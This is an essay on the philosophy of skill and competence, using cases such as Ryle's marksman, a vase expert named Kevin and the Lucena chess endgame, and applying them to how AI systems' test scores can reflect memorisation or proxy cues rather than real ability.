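# When a Successful Performance Shows Skill: Competence, the Right Kind of Reasons, and AI Systems

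## What it means for a performance to show a skill

A skill is an ability gained or improved through practice, and people usually find out whether someone has one by watching what they do. But a good result doesn't always show skill, because it can also come from chance, a remembered answer or a trick that happens to work. Philosophers who study action and knowledge have asked how a success must be connected to a skill in order to show it. A common answer is that the performer must have succeeded by responding to what matters for doing the task well. Some philosophers now apply that answer to AI systems too, where the usual evidence of skill is a test score.

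### Luck or skill

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) gives the example of a soldier who hits the bull's-eye on a shooting range. The shot alone does not settle whether he hit it by luck or by skill, because any single performance could come about by accident or mechanically. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises from which it follows. A boy who is thinking about cricket may give by rote the same correct answer to a multiplication problem that another boy works out.

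So the onlooker needs evidence beyond the one shot, and Ryle lists several kinds. A soldier with the skill can repeat the hit, or come close to it, in a stronger wind, at a different distance or with a moving target. If his second shot lands wide, the next few will probably get closer and closer to the centre. He generally checks his breathing before he pulls the trigger, as he did this time. He can advise the man beside him what allowance to make for wind and refraction. His past record and his explanations or excuses for his shots also count. No single item is decisive, but "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" will generally establish beyond reasonable doubt whether he has the skill.

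His past record shows only how often he hits the target. His shooting when the wind and range change shows whether he adjusts, which seems to be better evidence of skill. If an instructor aimed a rifle and clamped it to a bench, someone could hit a hundred bull's-eyes in still air just by pulling the trigger, and those hits would show nothing about that person's skill.

Ryle also describes a successful move that spectators would put down to luck. A drunkard at a chessboard makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators call it luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have no tactical connection with the position, if he would be unlikely to repeat the move in the same situation or applaud it in another player, and if he cannot explain why he made it. His inability to explain the move is only a clue, because a boy who has picked up chess by watching others may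 be unable to state the rules but still knows how to play if he makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats.

Ryle asks separately whether the soldier has a marksman's skills and whether he used them on this shot. A trained marksman can sneeze, jerk the trigger and still hit the bull's-eye by luck.

### Some terms

A *performance* is anything done that can succeed or fail by some standard, such as a shot, a judgement or an answer. *Ability* is the general word for what someone or something can do. A *competence* is a disposition to succeed at a kind of performance when the performer is in the right condition and circumstances, and a *skill* is a competence that practice or training has produced or refined. Ernest Sosa, the most influential recent writer on the subject, instead treats "competence" and "ability" as equivalent, and a reviewer of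 his 2007 book *A Virtue Epistemology* says that Sosa does not try to explain the notion in any detail.

A disposition concerns what would happen under certain conditions. In Ryle's example, calling glass brittle means that it would shatter if struck, so a pane that is never struck is still brittle. When a struck pane does shatter, the shattering *manifests* its brittleness. The soldier's bull's-eye shows skill only if it manifests his marksmanship in the same way. The hit has to come from his competence, and it is not enough that a competent man fired the shot.

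Skills show themselves in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in more or less one. This is why the list of evidence about the soldier is so mixed. Ryle thought this also set skills apart from habits. Drill produces habits, where each performance is a replica of the one before, while training produces skills, where the performer changes what he does in light of what has just happened. Most people walk along a pavement by habit, but Ryle's mountaineer, crossing ice-covered rocks in a high wind in the dark, tests his footing, is ready for emergencies and drops whatever does not work.

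### Three kinds of reason

The mountaineer is responding to reasons, but "reason" can mean several things. Suppose a woman pours a carton of milk down the sink because she sees that the date on it has passed. She has not smelled the milk, but it has in fact turned. The fact that it has turned is a *normative reason*, because it counts in favour of pouring the milk away whether or not she knows it. The fact that the date has passed is her *motivating reason*, the consideration for which she acted. She has been strict about dates ever since spoiled food put her in hospital. She did not weigh up that illness at the sink, but it helps to explain what she did, so it is an *explanatory reason*. Motivating reasons are explanatory too, but the illness shows that not all explanatory reasons are motivating.

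Her decision was correct, but if the milk had spoiled a few days before its date, she would have put it back in the fridge. The date is a *proxy*, meaning that it correlates with what matters in some settings but is not the same thing.

### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, work through the same difficulty with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The natural test is to collect some vases of both sorts and ask him about each one. He succeeds on a vase when his judgement agrees with what the testers already know about it. The testers must first decide how bright the room is, how long Kevin gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. They also need suitable vases. If every vase in the test came from the Yuan dynasty, a high score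 would be evidence that Kevin can spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike.

One correct verdict proves little, because Kevin could have guessed. Harding and Sharadin point out that he may lack the ability to detect forgeries even if he gets the answer right over a wide array of vases. He may have seen all of these vases before, along with their labels, and memorised which is which. That would show that he can recognise vases, but it would give no evidence that he can detect a forgery. He may be sorting the vases by wear, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Or he may be guessing at random and having an extraordinary run of luck.

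A larger test makes it less likely that Kevin could succeed by guessing. Someone who tosses a fair coin for each vase has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row, and about one in a million of getting twenty. But if the extra vases come from the same collection, a larger test doesn't rule out memory or wear, since Kevin will remember those labels too and the worn vases will still be the fakes. The testers need vases he has never seen to check whether he is relying on memory, and a pristine forgery and a chipped Ming to check whether he is relying on wear. With these vases, as with the strengthening wind on the rifle range, the lucky method and the skilled one give different results.

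Harding and Sharadin concede in a note that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase there is, or had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer on all vases, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries by that means. They also allow that he could hold down a job with an auctioneer who handles only vases he has seen before, though he would then have an ability confined to that saleroom and lack the more general one. They therefore accept a crude method if it keeps working. They object to sorting by wear because it would fail as soon as somebody forged a vase and looked after it.

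So even a great deal of success is not enough for skill, nor is it necessary. Suppose that Kevin can tell the vases apart but does badly on the test because he is distracted or the light is poor. Harding and Sharadin say that he still has the ability, and they borrow a distinction familiar in cognitive science between competence, which stays the same across such situations, and performance, which many incidental things can spoil. This seems right, but there must be a limit to such excuses, or nobody would ever count as lacking a skill. If Kevin blames the lighting, he is committed to predicting that he would do better in good light. If he does no better in good light, or in any other conditions that the testers can arrange, they can no longer excuse his failure.

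### The thesis and where it comes from

What goes wrong when Kevin memorises or sorts by wear, and what goes right when a real expert sorts the same vases, is the subject of a general claim:

*A success manifests a competence only if the performer's sensitivity to the right considerations explains it.*

A performance is sensitive to a consideration if it would change in the fitting way were that consideration different. The expert judges a vase by features such as its glaze and brushwork, so her verdict would change if the glaze were wrong but not if someone scuffed a genuine vase. The Kevin who sorts by wear would change his verdict because of the scuff but not because of the glaze. He and the expert may hand in identical answer sheets, but on this thesis only hers shows skill in detecting forgeries.

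The word "explains" matters because it rules out an expert who is perfectly sensitive to glaze but on this occasion overheard the answer. Ryle might have been wary of the word, since he insisted that his inquiry about the soldier was not into causes. He was asking whether certain "could" and "would" statements about what the man does in other conditions were true. One can read the thesis in Ryle's way, taking the explanation to consist in facts about what the performer would do, or one can take it to require some particular process inside the performer. Tests of behaviour bear directly on the first reading and only indirectly on the second.

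Harding and Sharadin present the thesis in a note, as an idea already in the philosophical literature on competence. It holds that a performance manifests a competence when sensitivity to the "right" kind of reasons explains its accuracy and sensitivity to the "wrong" kind does not. They offer no argument for it there, but cite Sosa (2010) and Sharadin (2016) for discussion. The support for the thesis has two parts.

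The Sosa work is very probably *How competence matters in epistemology* (2010), an article in *Philosophical Perspectives*. Sosa generally treats beliefs as performances, like shots at a target. Kvanvig (2010), in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, quotes the central formula from Sosa's 2007 book, which says that a belief can be accurate (true), adroit (it manifests competence) and apt ("true because competent"). This formula covers the half of the thesis about manifestation, which requires the success to come from the competence, but it does not mention reasons or considerations.

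The other half comes from Sharadin (2016), *Reasons Wrong and Right*, which has no account of competence or skill. Sharadin is discussing normative reasons, which count in favour of what they are reasons for. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, also treat both kinds as normative reasons. Suppose that criminals will torture your family unless you believe that a concert begins at eight. That is a strong but peculiar reason to believe it. A dim memory that last year's concert began at eight is a weak reason, but not a peculiar one. Sharadin explains the difference using standards that apply to a thing simply because of the kind of thing it is. The standard for belief is truth, and the standard for a chess move is, roughly, advancing checkmate. A right kind of reason is evidence that the belief or move meets its standard. If castling will probably lead to mate,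 that is the right kind of reason to castle, whereas an offer of money to castle is the wrong kind.

Together, the two halves plausibly imply that a player who castles only for the money and happens to bring mate closer has made a good move but shown no skill at chess. They fit Kevin's case less well. In a collection where the worn vases are the forgeries, wear is evidence that the verdict "forgery" is true, so by Sharadin's definition it would seem to be a reason of the right kind, unlike a bribe. The thesis therefore needs a notion of "right consideration" that excludes local proxies such as wear as well as bribes, and philosophers disagree about how to supply one.

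They also disagree about whether competence or reasons are more basic. *The Place of Reasons in Epistemology* defends the view that possessing reasons, and properly basing a belief on them, both rest on "the deeper property of competence". *What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be* instead defines competence, indirectly, in terms of reasons. The thesis doesn't depend on either view as long as it states only a necessary condition for manifesting competence. Using it to define competence would require treating reasons as more basic.

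### The same question about AI systems

People who test AI systems face all the possibilities that arose with Kevin. A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, learns from an enormous body of writing that may include the test questions and their answers, so it may be like the Kevin who memorised the labels. It may also have learned a feature of the questions that correlates with the correct answer, as wear did with forgery. Luck is the least likely possibility, though Harding and Sharadin note that a program choosing every fragment at random would occasionally produce any answer that a real model gives. The counterpart of bad lighting is the wording of the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. Rewording it can change the results considerably, but they argue that the underlying ability stays the same. They leave open whether such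 systems are agents. The thesis can be applied to a model without settling that, at least to begin with, because it concerns what the model's answers are sensitive to and does not mention motives.

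## Stating which ability is claimed, and under what conditions

Anyone who wants to test for a skill must first say what the performer is supposed to be able to do, and "can" has more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket or ball. She can still serve in the sense that she has learned how and has done it many times. This is a *generic* ability, which is not tied to a time. She lacks the *specific* ability to serve here and now. A player standing at the service line with a racket and ball has both.

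Claims about skill are nearly always claims about generic abilities, but a generic ability can be narrow. A tennis player may be able to serve only in still air, on a well-kept court, with nobody distracting her. She keeps this ability even at home in bed, so it is generic, but reporting it simply as "she can serve" would be misleading.

"Can" also sometimes means "could learn to". The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that "John can speak Greek" may mean that John is fluent, or only that, unlike an ape, he has a brain and vocal tract that would let him become fluent. Evidence that he could learn Greek is not evidence that he already speaks it.

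### Three analyses of "can"

Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed what may be called the possibility analysis, on which "S can do A" is true if S's doing A is compatible with the relevant facts. The context of the conversation determines which facts are relevant. Suppose that Jane knows how to ride a bicycle but someone has stolen hers. "Jane can ride a bicycle" is true if the speakers are considering only her legs and sense of balance, but false if they also take the theft into account. The analysis therefore uses one formula for both generic and specific abilities.

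The possibility analysis makes abilities too easy to have. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) describes a game of darts in which Jo needs a bullseye to win. Her small child Susie, who hardly ever hits the board, begs to take the turn and says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about Susie's arm or the room rules out a bullseye, so the possibility analysis implies that she is right, yet nobody would let her take the throw on that basis. Counting only what happens in normal situations doesn't solve the problem, because it would also exclude things Susie can do. She can certainly say Wittgenstein's sentence "The world is everything that is the case", though that would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting a bullseye.

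Anthony Kenny raised a related problem in 1975. Given a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he could not pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Yet in any possible situation where he draws a red-or-black card, he draws either a red one or a black one. In its simplest form, the possibility analysis therefore implies that he has at least one of the two abilities he lacks, even though he cannot control the colour. *Ability and Possibility* traces many of the analysis's problems to its treating even an accidental performance as proof of ability.

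Some philosophers think that even an accidental success proves an ability of some kind. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) describes a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke and then argues that, since he hit it on that throw, he was able to hit it on that throw. This is hard to deny. But Kenny held that a hopeless player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime does not have the ability to hit it. The two views need not conflict, because Boylan's player claims a specific ability, confined to one throw, while Kenny seems to have in mind an ability that the player could use again.

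The simple conditional analysis, which has roots in Hume, says that S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. This does better with Susie, since she would certainly utter the sentence if she tried, but it isn't clear that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. However, J. L. Austin (1956) and Keith Lehrer (1968) raised well-known objections to the analysis.

Austin's objection concerns a good golfer who tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, yet he seems to have been able to hole it. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of red sugar balls and having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one.

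A defender of the analysis can fairly reply to Austin that the golfer lacked the specific ability on that stroke, and that we hesitate to say so only because he kept his generic ability to sink putts like it. Lehrer's case is harder to answer. Donald Davidson suggested replacing "if S tried" with a condition about S's beliefs and desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the man's aversion prevents him from having the desire.

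Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but change what the person tries to do. On their act-conditional analysis, S can do A if and only if there is some "practically available" action such that S would do A if S tried to do that action. Suppose a freak gust makes a skilled golfer miss a shot that he would have made if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. He was able to make the shot, because aiming there was practically available to him. A weaker golfer would probably have missed even if he had known about the wind. Taking a sugar ball is not practically available to the man with the aversion, so he is not able to take one.

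Whether a person can do A depends largely on which actions count as available to her, which the paper illustrates with a grid of a hundred buttons. One button wins a prize, and Lizzie, who gets one press, does not know which. She can press any button, including the winning one, but it would be odd to say that she can win. The point is clearer if she is in a falling plane and one of the buttons turns on the autopilot. If she told the crew "I can turn it on", they would rightly blame her when they learned that she had no idea which button to press. So an action normally counts as available only if the person could reasonably choose it as a way of doing A, which requires knowing that it is a way of doing A. A bystander who knows that the seventh button wins may still say that Lizzie can win, because she just has to press it. He is then judging her situation by all the facts, not only by what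 she knows.

An obvious worry is that "practically available" already assumes the notion of ability. Taking a sugar ball is available to most people but not to the man with the aversion, and the natural explanation is that they are able to choose it and he isn't. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that their account may be somewhat circular, and say they want to clarify ability rather than reduce it to something else.

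Flukes are a more serious problem for judging skill. Suppose Susie throws at the bullseye and hits it by luck. Throwing at it was an option for her, and she hit it when she tried, so the analysis implies that she was able to hit it on that throw. The paper leaves open whether "can" requires more than an accidental connection between the person and the result, though it tentatively favors the view that the word merely suggests a stronger connection. That may well be right about the English word, but then a claim about a specific ability can be true because of luck, so it isn't enough to establish skill.

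Their account of generic ability comes closer. Someone has a generic ability to do A if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, some action available to her would result in her doing A if she tried it. George may have the generic ability to make ratatouille even when his larder is empty, because in the normal situations for making it, the cook has the ingredients. Anyone who claims a generic ability should therefore be ready to say which situations are normal and what proportion of successes is enough.

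### Seat, shape and situation

Sosa's work on competence helps with the question of normal situations. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* traces his answer to a 1981 paper, which required only that a way of forming beliefs lead to the truth given the person's "normal state and surroundings". He later divided a complete competence into three parts, using driving as one example. The *seat* is the driver's basic ability, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as located in the brain, nervous system and body. The *shape* is her present condition, such as being awake and sober. The *situation* is everything outside her that driving well requires, such as a passable road and tolerable weather.

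Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, considers a driver who is sleepy and slightly drunk, and who may also be caught in a hurricane. She is still a competent driver in one sense, because she has the seat (the underlying ability to drive). But she lacks the complete competence, because she is not in the right shape (her own condition) or, in the hurricane, the right situation (her surroundings). Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether she is competent to drive tonight.

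It also shows where the fault lies when she fails. If she is rested and sober but the hurricane blows her off the road, the fault lies in the situation, and the failure casts no doubt on her driving. If she drifts across the centre line on a calm night after several glasses of wine, the fault lies in her shape. If she is sober and alert, the road is dry and the car is sound, and she still can't keep to her lane, the fault probably lies in the seat. An examiner who sees only a crash on a stormy night cannot tell which of these was at fault, and has to test her again when she is rested and the weather has cleared.

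Harding and Sharadin's distinction between Kevin's *competence* and his *performance* goes back to Noam Chomsky, who drew it for language in 1965. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence because she is tired still knows her grammar. But Chomsky and Sosa use "competence" slightly differently. Chomsky's competence corresponds roughly to what Sosa calls the seat, which a driver keeps when she falls asleep, even though she loses her complete competence.

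Success in bad conditions is informative too. Pino (2025), in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, argues that an archer is more competent the wider the range of shapes he can be in (such as drugged) and situations he can face (such as wind and rain) and still succeed. Missing in a gale may be excusable, but an archer who can still hit the target in one is more competent.

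If the conditions could be chosen freely, almost anyone would count as competent at almost anything. Even a poor archer can hit a barn door from a yard away. In 2010 Sosa replied that the conditions under which a society values good performance help determine which combinations of seat, shape and situation count as competence. People judge eyesight by how well someone sees when sober, alert and in good light, because that is when they mostly rely on it. Similarly, a good driver doesn't have to drive well in a hurricane. This seems right for driving and eyesight, where custom has already fixed the conditions, but where there is no such custom, whoever claims that someone has an ability has to state the conditions.

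### Does the competence belong to the performer alone?

If the weather is part of a driver's complete competence, she loses that competence when a storm arrives and regains it when the storm passes, though nothing about her has changed. Some philosophers find this unacceptable because they think competences are dispositions and dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning they depend only on what their bearer is like.

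George Molnar defended the view that dispositions are intrinsic. Jennifer McKitrick denies that they all are, and one of her examples is a key's power to open a particular lock. If someone replaces the lock on the front door, the key can no longer open that door, although the key itself has not changed. Gómez Alonso replies that McKitrick reaches this result only by using a very broad notion of a property. He thinks that a glass packed in styrofoam still has the power to break and that the packing only stops it from breaking. In the same way, a storm would prevent the driver from exercising her competence without taking it away. Alan Millar, by contrast, holds that abilities are always relative to favourable environments, although he too recognises a general ability that people keep when conditions become unfavourable.

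Gómez Alonso suggests that practical interests determine which environments people mention when they describe an ability, and that philosophers should not treat those interests as part of the ability itself. Much of the dispute seems to be about what to call a competence, since both sides can agree on how the driver would do in calm weather and in a storm. But the underlying distinction has practical consequences. Suppose a hospital wants to hire a surgeon with an excellent record, but her old colleagues quietly caught many of her mistakes. She will bring whatever is intrinsic to her to the new job, but not her colleagues. The hospital needs to know how well she would do without their help, and her record only shows how well she did with it.

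### How often is often enough?

Competence does not require success every time. A baseball batter who gets a hit in three of every ten at-bats is very good. Mandelkern and colleagues make the same point about the basketball player Stephen Curry, who can make a difficult three-point shot even if he misses most of the time. They suggest that a low success rate may be enough where the usual rate is low. However, an airline pilot who landed safely nine times out of ten would not count as able to land a plane.

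How reliable a performer must be therefore depends on how bad failure would be and why we are asking, as well as on how difficult the task is. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, a single instance may be enough to cause concern. Philosophers probably avoid giving a figure because the standard varies in this way. Sosa requires that a competent performer succeed "reliably enough" when she tries. In a 2020 book, Romy Jaster requires success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant possible situations in which the person intends to do the thing.

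Jaster's proportion covers possible situations, which may differ a good deal from those in the person's record, just as the wind and range may change for Ryle's soldier. Sosa, as Gómez Alonso quotes him, requires a "sufficient spread of possible shots". The record is a sample from that spread, and it is a poor sample if all the shots in it were much the same.

A testable claim might read, "In daylight, with a minute to handle each vase, she can tell Ming vases from modern forgeries at least eight times in ten." If she gets only five in ten right under those conditions, that is evidence against the claim.

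### Ruling out luck

The batter's three in ten is impressive because a person swinging blindly would hardly ever get a hit. Five in ten on the vases would be no evidence of skill, because tossing a coin for each vase would do as well on average. We can calculate how often a coin-tosser would get more than five right.

With ten vases there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Exactly one pattern has all ten right, ten patterns have nine right, and 45 have eight right. So the probability of getting at least eight right by guessing is

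(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 56 / 1,024, or about 5.5%.

With twenty vases, 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns have sixteen or more right, so the probability of scoring at least 80% by guessing falls to about 0.6%. With a hundred vases, it is less than one in a billion.

A guesser has a 5.5% chance of passing the ten-vase test, but the chance that someone who passed was guessing also depends on how rare the skill is. Suppose a thousand people say they can spot forgeries, and that ten of them can and always pass, while the other 990 guess. About 54 of the guessers will get at least eight out of ten, so only ten of the roughly 64 people who pass will have the skill. If the test has twenty vases and a pass mark of sixteen, only about six guessers will pass, so most of the people who pass will have the skill.

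More trials can rule out luck, but they can't show how a person reached his answers, so a longer test doesn't guard against a method that isn't random, such as Kevin's memorising or his sorting by wear. If eight in ten vases in a collection are forgeries, a man who calls every vase a forgery will get about 80 right out of a hundred, and about 800 out of a thousand, without looking at any of them.

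## Deciding which considerations are the right ones

Anyone checking whether Kevin sorts vases by their glaze or their wear must first decide which of the two his verdicts ought to depend on. Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem about attitudes such as admiration and belief, called the *wrong kind of reasons problem*.

### Being paid to admire someone

Sharadin gives the example of Lara, whose generosity is a reason to admire her. Suppose that her benefactor will also pay you to admire her. The payment counts in favour of admiring her too, and if it is large enough it may be the stronger reason. But unlike her generosity, it does not help to make her admirable.

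This matters most to philosophers who define values in terms of attitudes. On a *fitting attitude* account, for example, an admirable person is roughly someone people ought to admire. In *Value and the Right Kind of Reason*, Schroeder (2008) explains how rewards can make definitions like this give the wrong result. If the reward for admiring a despicable man is high enough, perhaps you ought to admire him, and the definition would count him as admirable. A reward for not admiring a good person would cause the opposite mistake.

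Schroeder thinks the problem arises wherever there is a correct way of doing something. A millionaire might offer a man tying a knot thousands of dollars to just leave one rope lying across the other. Terrorists might threaten a chess player's family unless she botches a winning endgame. Someone might promise a fortune to charity if the person laying the table for a White House state dinner puts the salad forks next to the soup spoons. These are strong reasons to do as asked, but they don't change the correct way to tie a knot, win the endgame or lay the table.

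A good solution should therefore cover activities as well as attitudes. This counts against a proposal by the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who thinks that the right kind of reason for an attitude bears on a question, and that answering the question amounts to having the attitude. Concluding that the concert begins at eight amounts to believing it, so evidence about the starting time is the right kind of reason for that belief. But Schroeder points out that nobody ties a knot just by answering a question. Sharadin adds that the proposal doesn't even fit admiration, because you could settle every question about Lara's character and still not admire her.

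### Shared reasons and built-in standards

Schroeder's own solution proposes that the right kind of reasons for an activity are the ones that anyone engaged in it must have, just because they are engaged in it. Everyone who plays a particular chess endgame has a reason to keep the king safe from checks because they are playing that endgame. The terrorists have given one player a reason to botch it, but other people who play the same endgame have no such reason. Even if terrorists threatened every chess player, the threat would still be the wrong kind of reason, since people could play the endgame without it. Moral reasons don't qualify either, because people have them whatever they are doing, so even if it is wrong to laugh at a cruel joke, that doesn't make the joke less funny.

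In the case of knots, Schroeder traces the shared reasons to an aim that everyone who ties them has. On this view, anyone who is really tying a knot, and not just fiddling with rope, must be trying at least a little to make the ropes hold together. That aim gives them a reason not to leave one rope lying across the other.

Attitudes are harder, because people don't usually admire someone in pursuit of an aim. Schroeder suggests that admiration tends to make us emulate the people we admire, so anyone who admires people has a reason to admire only those worth emulating. Sharadin replies that you can admire someone's lifelong commitment to saving the rain forests without being moved to do the same. Schroeder also suggests that we all have a reason not to represent people falsely. Sharadin objects that this could explain why we shouldn't admire Lara if she is not generous, but not why her generosity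 is a reason to admire her. He also doesn't think we have a general reason to represent things truly, because then we would have a reason to learn every number in the phone book.

These objections are strong when applied to admiration and belief. They are much weaker against Schroeder's account of knots and chess, because people tie knots and play chess with an aim. Most skills are skills at activities like these.

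Sharadin agrees with Schroeder that the right kind of reasons bear on whether something is correct, but he thinks the standard of correctness comes from the kind of thing in question, not from reasons that people share. A map of the London Underground is inaccurate if a line is missing, but a paint splatter that happens to look like that map isn't an inaccurate map, because it isn't a map. Sharadin offers the comparison as a clue to a puzzle about imagination. If a mad billionaire will pay you a million dollars to believe that the Democrats will keep the Senate, the money is the wrong kind of reason to believe it. If he will pay you to imagine it, the reason doesn't seem odd. A natural explanation is that beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true.

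Lord and Sylvan (2019), in *Reasons*, apply the distinction to performances. Kenny, a Boy Scout, is tying a half hitch, and placing the left part of the rope over the right would be an efficient next step. This is the right kind of reason to place it there. Another scout, Billy, offers him $20 to depart from the handbook, which is the wrong kind of reason to move the rope differently. They add that Kenny could ignore the efficient step and still bumble his way to a correct half hitch, but his choices along the way would be open to criticism. Like Sharadin, they trace the difference between the two kinds of reason to the standard built into the activity, though they report in a note that Sharadin now finds this approach too restrictive.

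Lord and Sylvan's main point is that a reason can be of the right kind without being a good reason to do anything. If a bad recipe for cacio e pepe, a Roman pasta dish, requires extra cheese at the table, that is the right kind of reason to add cheese relative to the recipe, but a cook who wants a good dinner may have no reason to follow it. Lord and Sylvan also mention ritual killings, which have their own standards, although taking part in one plausibly doesn't give the killer a genuine reason to meet those standards.

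This is a problem for philosophers who want to explain all values in terms of reasons, but it helps explain skill. A safecracker can be highly skilled even if he has no good reason to open the safe. The right considerations for his skill are the ones that bear on getting it open, so they need not be normative reasons in the full sense of counting in favour of what he does.

*The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* argues that the problem has no very clear shape outside fitting attitude theories, and that reasons to believe and reasons to intend are too different for a single explanation to cover both. If so, we cannot assume that an account of admiration will also work for chess. But someone judging a chess player only needs to know what a chess move should depend on.

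### The same chess move, made for different reasons

Schroeder's endgame is the Lucena position, in which a player with a rook and a pawn about to promote can beat an opponent who has only a rook. The standard method is to put the rook on the fourth rank, where it can later shield the king from checks. Schroeder notes that if the player puts it on the third rank, the opponent can capture the pawn and the game is an easy draw.

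Suppose that Anna and Ben reach this position in separate games and both move the rook to the fourth rank, Anna because it wins and Ben because his sponsor likes to see a rook there. The two moves are equally good, but only Anna's shows skill at the endgame. If the position were slightly different and the move no longer won, Anna would play something else and Ben would play the same move. If the sponsor came to prefer the third rank, Ben would throw away the win and Anna's play would not change.

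Ben's case also shows a difference between Schroeder's view and Sharadin's. If Ben isn't trying to win, Schroeder may have to deny that Ben is playing the endgame in the relevant sense, and so deny that he has the reasons other players have. On Sharadin's view, the standard applies to Ben's move because it is a chess move. Sharadin's view seems better, since we want to be able to say that Ben made a good move without showing skill. A cat knocking the rook onto the same square would be more like the paint splatter.

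A performance can show skill even when the player is motivated by money, as professionals often are. Suppose Anna's sponsor pays her to enter the tournament and promises her a bonus for every win. The money may explain why she is playing and why she is trying so hard, but the position still explains why she chooses one move over another. Whether she shows skill depends on what determines her choice of moves, not on why she wants to play well.

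Anna's bonus does raise a puzzle about reasons, though. The fact that a move wins is the right kind of reason to play it, but if winning also brings a bonus, the same fact seems to be the wrong kind of reason too. *Ambidextrous Reasons* argues that the wrong kind of reasons problem can't be solved if reasons are simply facts, because a solution would have to separate the two kinds completely. The bonus makes little difference to Anna's skill, however, because she can't earn it without finding the winning move.

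Which considerations are right also depends on what the player is doing. Schroeder says that moving the rook to the third rank is an incorrect way to play the Lucena position but a correct way to throw the match. A player who wants to lose without arousing suspicion has to understand the position quite well, and may show considerable skill at losing.

### What settles which considerations are right?

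One answer is that the activity determines which considerations are the right ones. In the philosophy of skill, an *action domain* is a cluster of actions grouped by their shared goals and standards of success. Dribbling, passing and shooting all belong to basketball, where an opponent's position is relevant to whether to pass but the number of empty seats in the stadium is not. Ben's case is easy on this view, because his sponsor's taste has no bearing on success at chess.

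This account handles Kevin's case less well. As Schroeder says, "activities come cheap", and sorting vases by their condition is an activity too. A restorer may be very good at it, and wear is the right thing for her to look at. Kevin's task is to detect forgeries, but the only standard for that task is that his verdicts be correct. That standard rules out bribes as considerations but not wear.

A stricter answer counts only the facts that make the performance correct, but this would rule out nearly all skill at judging by appearances. It works for arithmetic, where the sum of 23 and 34 is 57 because of those two numbers, and a competent adder responds to them. It also excludes wear, since wear doesn't make a vase a forgery, but it excludes the glaze for the same reason. The vase is a forgery because someone made it after the Ming dynasty and passed it off as Ming, and no expert can see that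 just by looking. Similarly, a doctor who recognises measles from a rash can't see the virus that makes her diagnosis correct.

The history of the disposition might also determine which considerations are the right ones. Harding and Sharadin mention the philosopher Ruth Millikan in connection with the idea that we can explain what something is for by how it came about. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Similarly, an expert on vases has tried many ways of looking at them and kept the ones that led to correct verdicts. The right considerations might be whatever made those habits successful. This idea is especially attractive for skills, since practice produces them.

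But Kevin may have practised too. Suppose he learned in the collection where the worn vases are the forgeries, with a teacher who corrected his mistakes, and he kept looking at wear because it led to correct verdicts. We could say that he learned to detect forgeries by their wear, or that he learned only to detect wear, and his history fits both descriptions. In the same way, frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, and philosophers disagree about whether the frog is detecting flies or just small, dark, moving things.

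Perhaps, then, which considerations are the right ones depends on who is judging the ability. Harding and Sharadin hold that a good test of an ability should resemble the conditions in which people will rely on it. If a program will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, its test should contain a higher proportion of those reviews. An auctioneer who handles only one collection may not mind that Kevin judges by wear, while a museum that buys from strangers will mind a great deal. They can agree about everything Kevin does and still disagree about whether he is any good.

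Interests can't settle everything, though. If Ben's sponsor declares him a gifted chess player because he puts his rooks where the sponsor likes them, the sponsor is mistaken, however much he cares about where they go. It seems better to choose the ability and the circumstances according to our interests, and then look to the facts to find out what works there. The museum wants someone who can detect forgeries from any source, so wear is a wrong consideration, because it does not indicate forgery in most other collections. A person's training history is still useful evidence, since someone who has learned from a single collection has probably picked up some of its peculiarities.

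### Experts rely on cues too

This leaves the problem that the expert also relies on proxies, since a good enough forger could copy the glaze and brushwork she judges by. Sylvan, in *Epistemic Reasons I*, describes reliable indicators as the clearest examples of objective normative reasons for belief. By that description, both glaze and the wear in Kevin's collection would count as such reasons.

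One difference is why each cue works. A glaze depends on the potter's materials and kiln, and so on when and where the potter made the vase. The wear in Kevin's collection depends mostly on how the owners treated each vase. With other owners, the vases would have the same glazes but might show quite different wear. This is only a difference of degree, because the glaze will also mislead the expert once forgers learn to reproduce it.

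Sylvan's work suggests also looking at how the person uses the cue. He extends Sosa's terms for beliefs to treating facts as reasons. Treating a fact as a reason is *correct* if it really is one, *competent* if the person does so through a general ability to treat facts of that sort correctly, and *apt* if that competence explains why the person got it right. Kevin correctly treats wear as a reason in this collection, but he would do the same in any other, so he is right only because of where he happens to be.

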